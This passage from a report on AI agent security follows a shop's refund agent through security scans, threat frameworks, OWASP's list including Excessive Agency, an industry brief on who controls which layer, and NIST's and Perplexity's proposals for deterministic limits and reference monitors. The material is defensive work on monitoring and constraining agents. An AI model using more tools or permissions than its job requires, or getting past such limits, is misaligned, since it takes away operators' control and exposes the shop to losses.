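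The scan's most serious finding is less convincing. TITO rated it critical that the agent sent its OpenAI key to an outside address in a web request, but programs that use OpenAI's service normally have to send their key that way. Leath and Huang also report that every agent with tools had critical findings. If that's true even of agents with good controls, the shop can't use the rating to tell a safe design from a dangerous one.

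Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3%, and unpredictable model behaviour was the least covered category. The ranking is weak evidence for choosing a framework, partly because a generative model produced the initial list of threats, although experts then reviewed it. The paper also reports that no framework covers most of any one category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% unless that figure is an average score rather than the share of threats covered.

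In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition of its separate list for language model applications, which draws on thousands of real incidents. Excessive Agency, meaning that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, now ranks third. The project also received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help operators enforce rules while an agent runs. The shop's 1,000-euro bound comes from its own prices and the number of refunds it expects, so none of these frameworks would have supplied it.

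### Who is responsible for which control

The shop wrote the gateway, but other companies supply the model, the harness and the platform. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, outside services, and users. It recommends that guidance for each party cover the layers that party controls, which makes the division fairly clear in the shop's case.

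**The model developer** should assess the risks of likely uses and make the model harder to manipulate. The shop also needs the developer to offer fixed model versions and announce changes. The developer can't prevent every bad refund, because it doesn't know which parcels arrived late.

**The harness maker** should provide a point where the shop's code can refuse any tool call, and record what happened. The brief calls the harness a "natural control point" for enforcement and logging, but its list of responsibilities defines harness providers without giving them specific duties. This gap matters because Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that popular agent frameworks run tool calls without checking their values by default. Leath and Huang saw the same pattern in the code they scanned, and attribute it to frameworks being designed for flexibility and ease of use.

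**The platform** should protect stored credentials, isolate workflows from each other and fix its flaws quickly. The brief has no category for automation platforms, so a company such as n8n fits best among the tool providers. The payment service is an outside service that could help by offering keys with built-in refund limits.

**The deploying organization** decides which tools the agent has, what the limits are and who can change them. The brief assigns sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs to deployers. Much of this work belongs with them, though AI developers have an interest in assigning it to their customers. Only the shop knows how many legitimate refunds to expect and how much it can afford to lose.

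The brief describes users as people who acquire an agent, choose its uses and grant its permissions, as someone does with a personal assistant. The shop's customers do none of these things, and some may be attackers, so the duties the brief gives to users also fall to the shop.

The shop shares responsibility for the agent with the model developer and the harness maker, but it shouldn't assume they will share the loss from a mistaken refund. The developer might improve the model and the harness maker might add a better check, but the shop pays the 50 euros unless a contract provides otherwise.

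### NIST's work and Perplexity's response

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a request for information on agent security, with responses due by March 9 (Federal Register, 2026). The responses would inform voluntary guidelines and NIST's own evaluations of agents (NIST, 2026). According to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), NIST received more than 80 substantive comments.

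NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards. The summary records the opinions of respondents, many of whom build or sell agents, so it isn't independent evidence that any particular control works.

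Related projects are under way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites a March report from NIST on the difficulty of monitoring deployed AI systems, a February concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, and an AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also cites NIST's plan to adapt SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. The catalogue already sets requirements for a reference monitor, and an adapted version could give a shop guidance on meeting them when a language model makes the requests.

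Perplexity's response argues for several layers of defence, at least one of which must make decisions without a language model. Its examples include lists of permitted tools and rate limits on financial transactions, much like the shop's gateway. It also proposes combining permissions based on an agent's role with a limit on the total risk the agent can take. For the shop, the role would permit refunds and the 1,000-euro limit would cap their total. The response asks NIST for a reference architecture that organizations could use as a checklist when designing, deploying or auditing agents.

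Perplexity runs agents for millions of users, but its response gives no failure rates from those products. The response also groups human confirmation with deterministic controls such as tool lists. The software can reliably show a confirmation request, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command. A checklist that gave equal weight to a refund limit and an approval button would overstate how much the button protects the shop.
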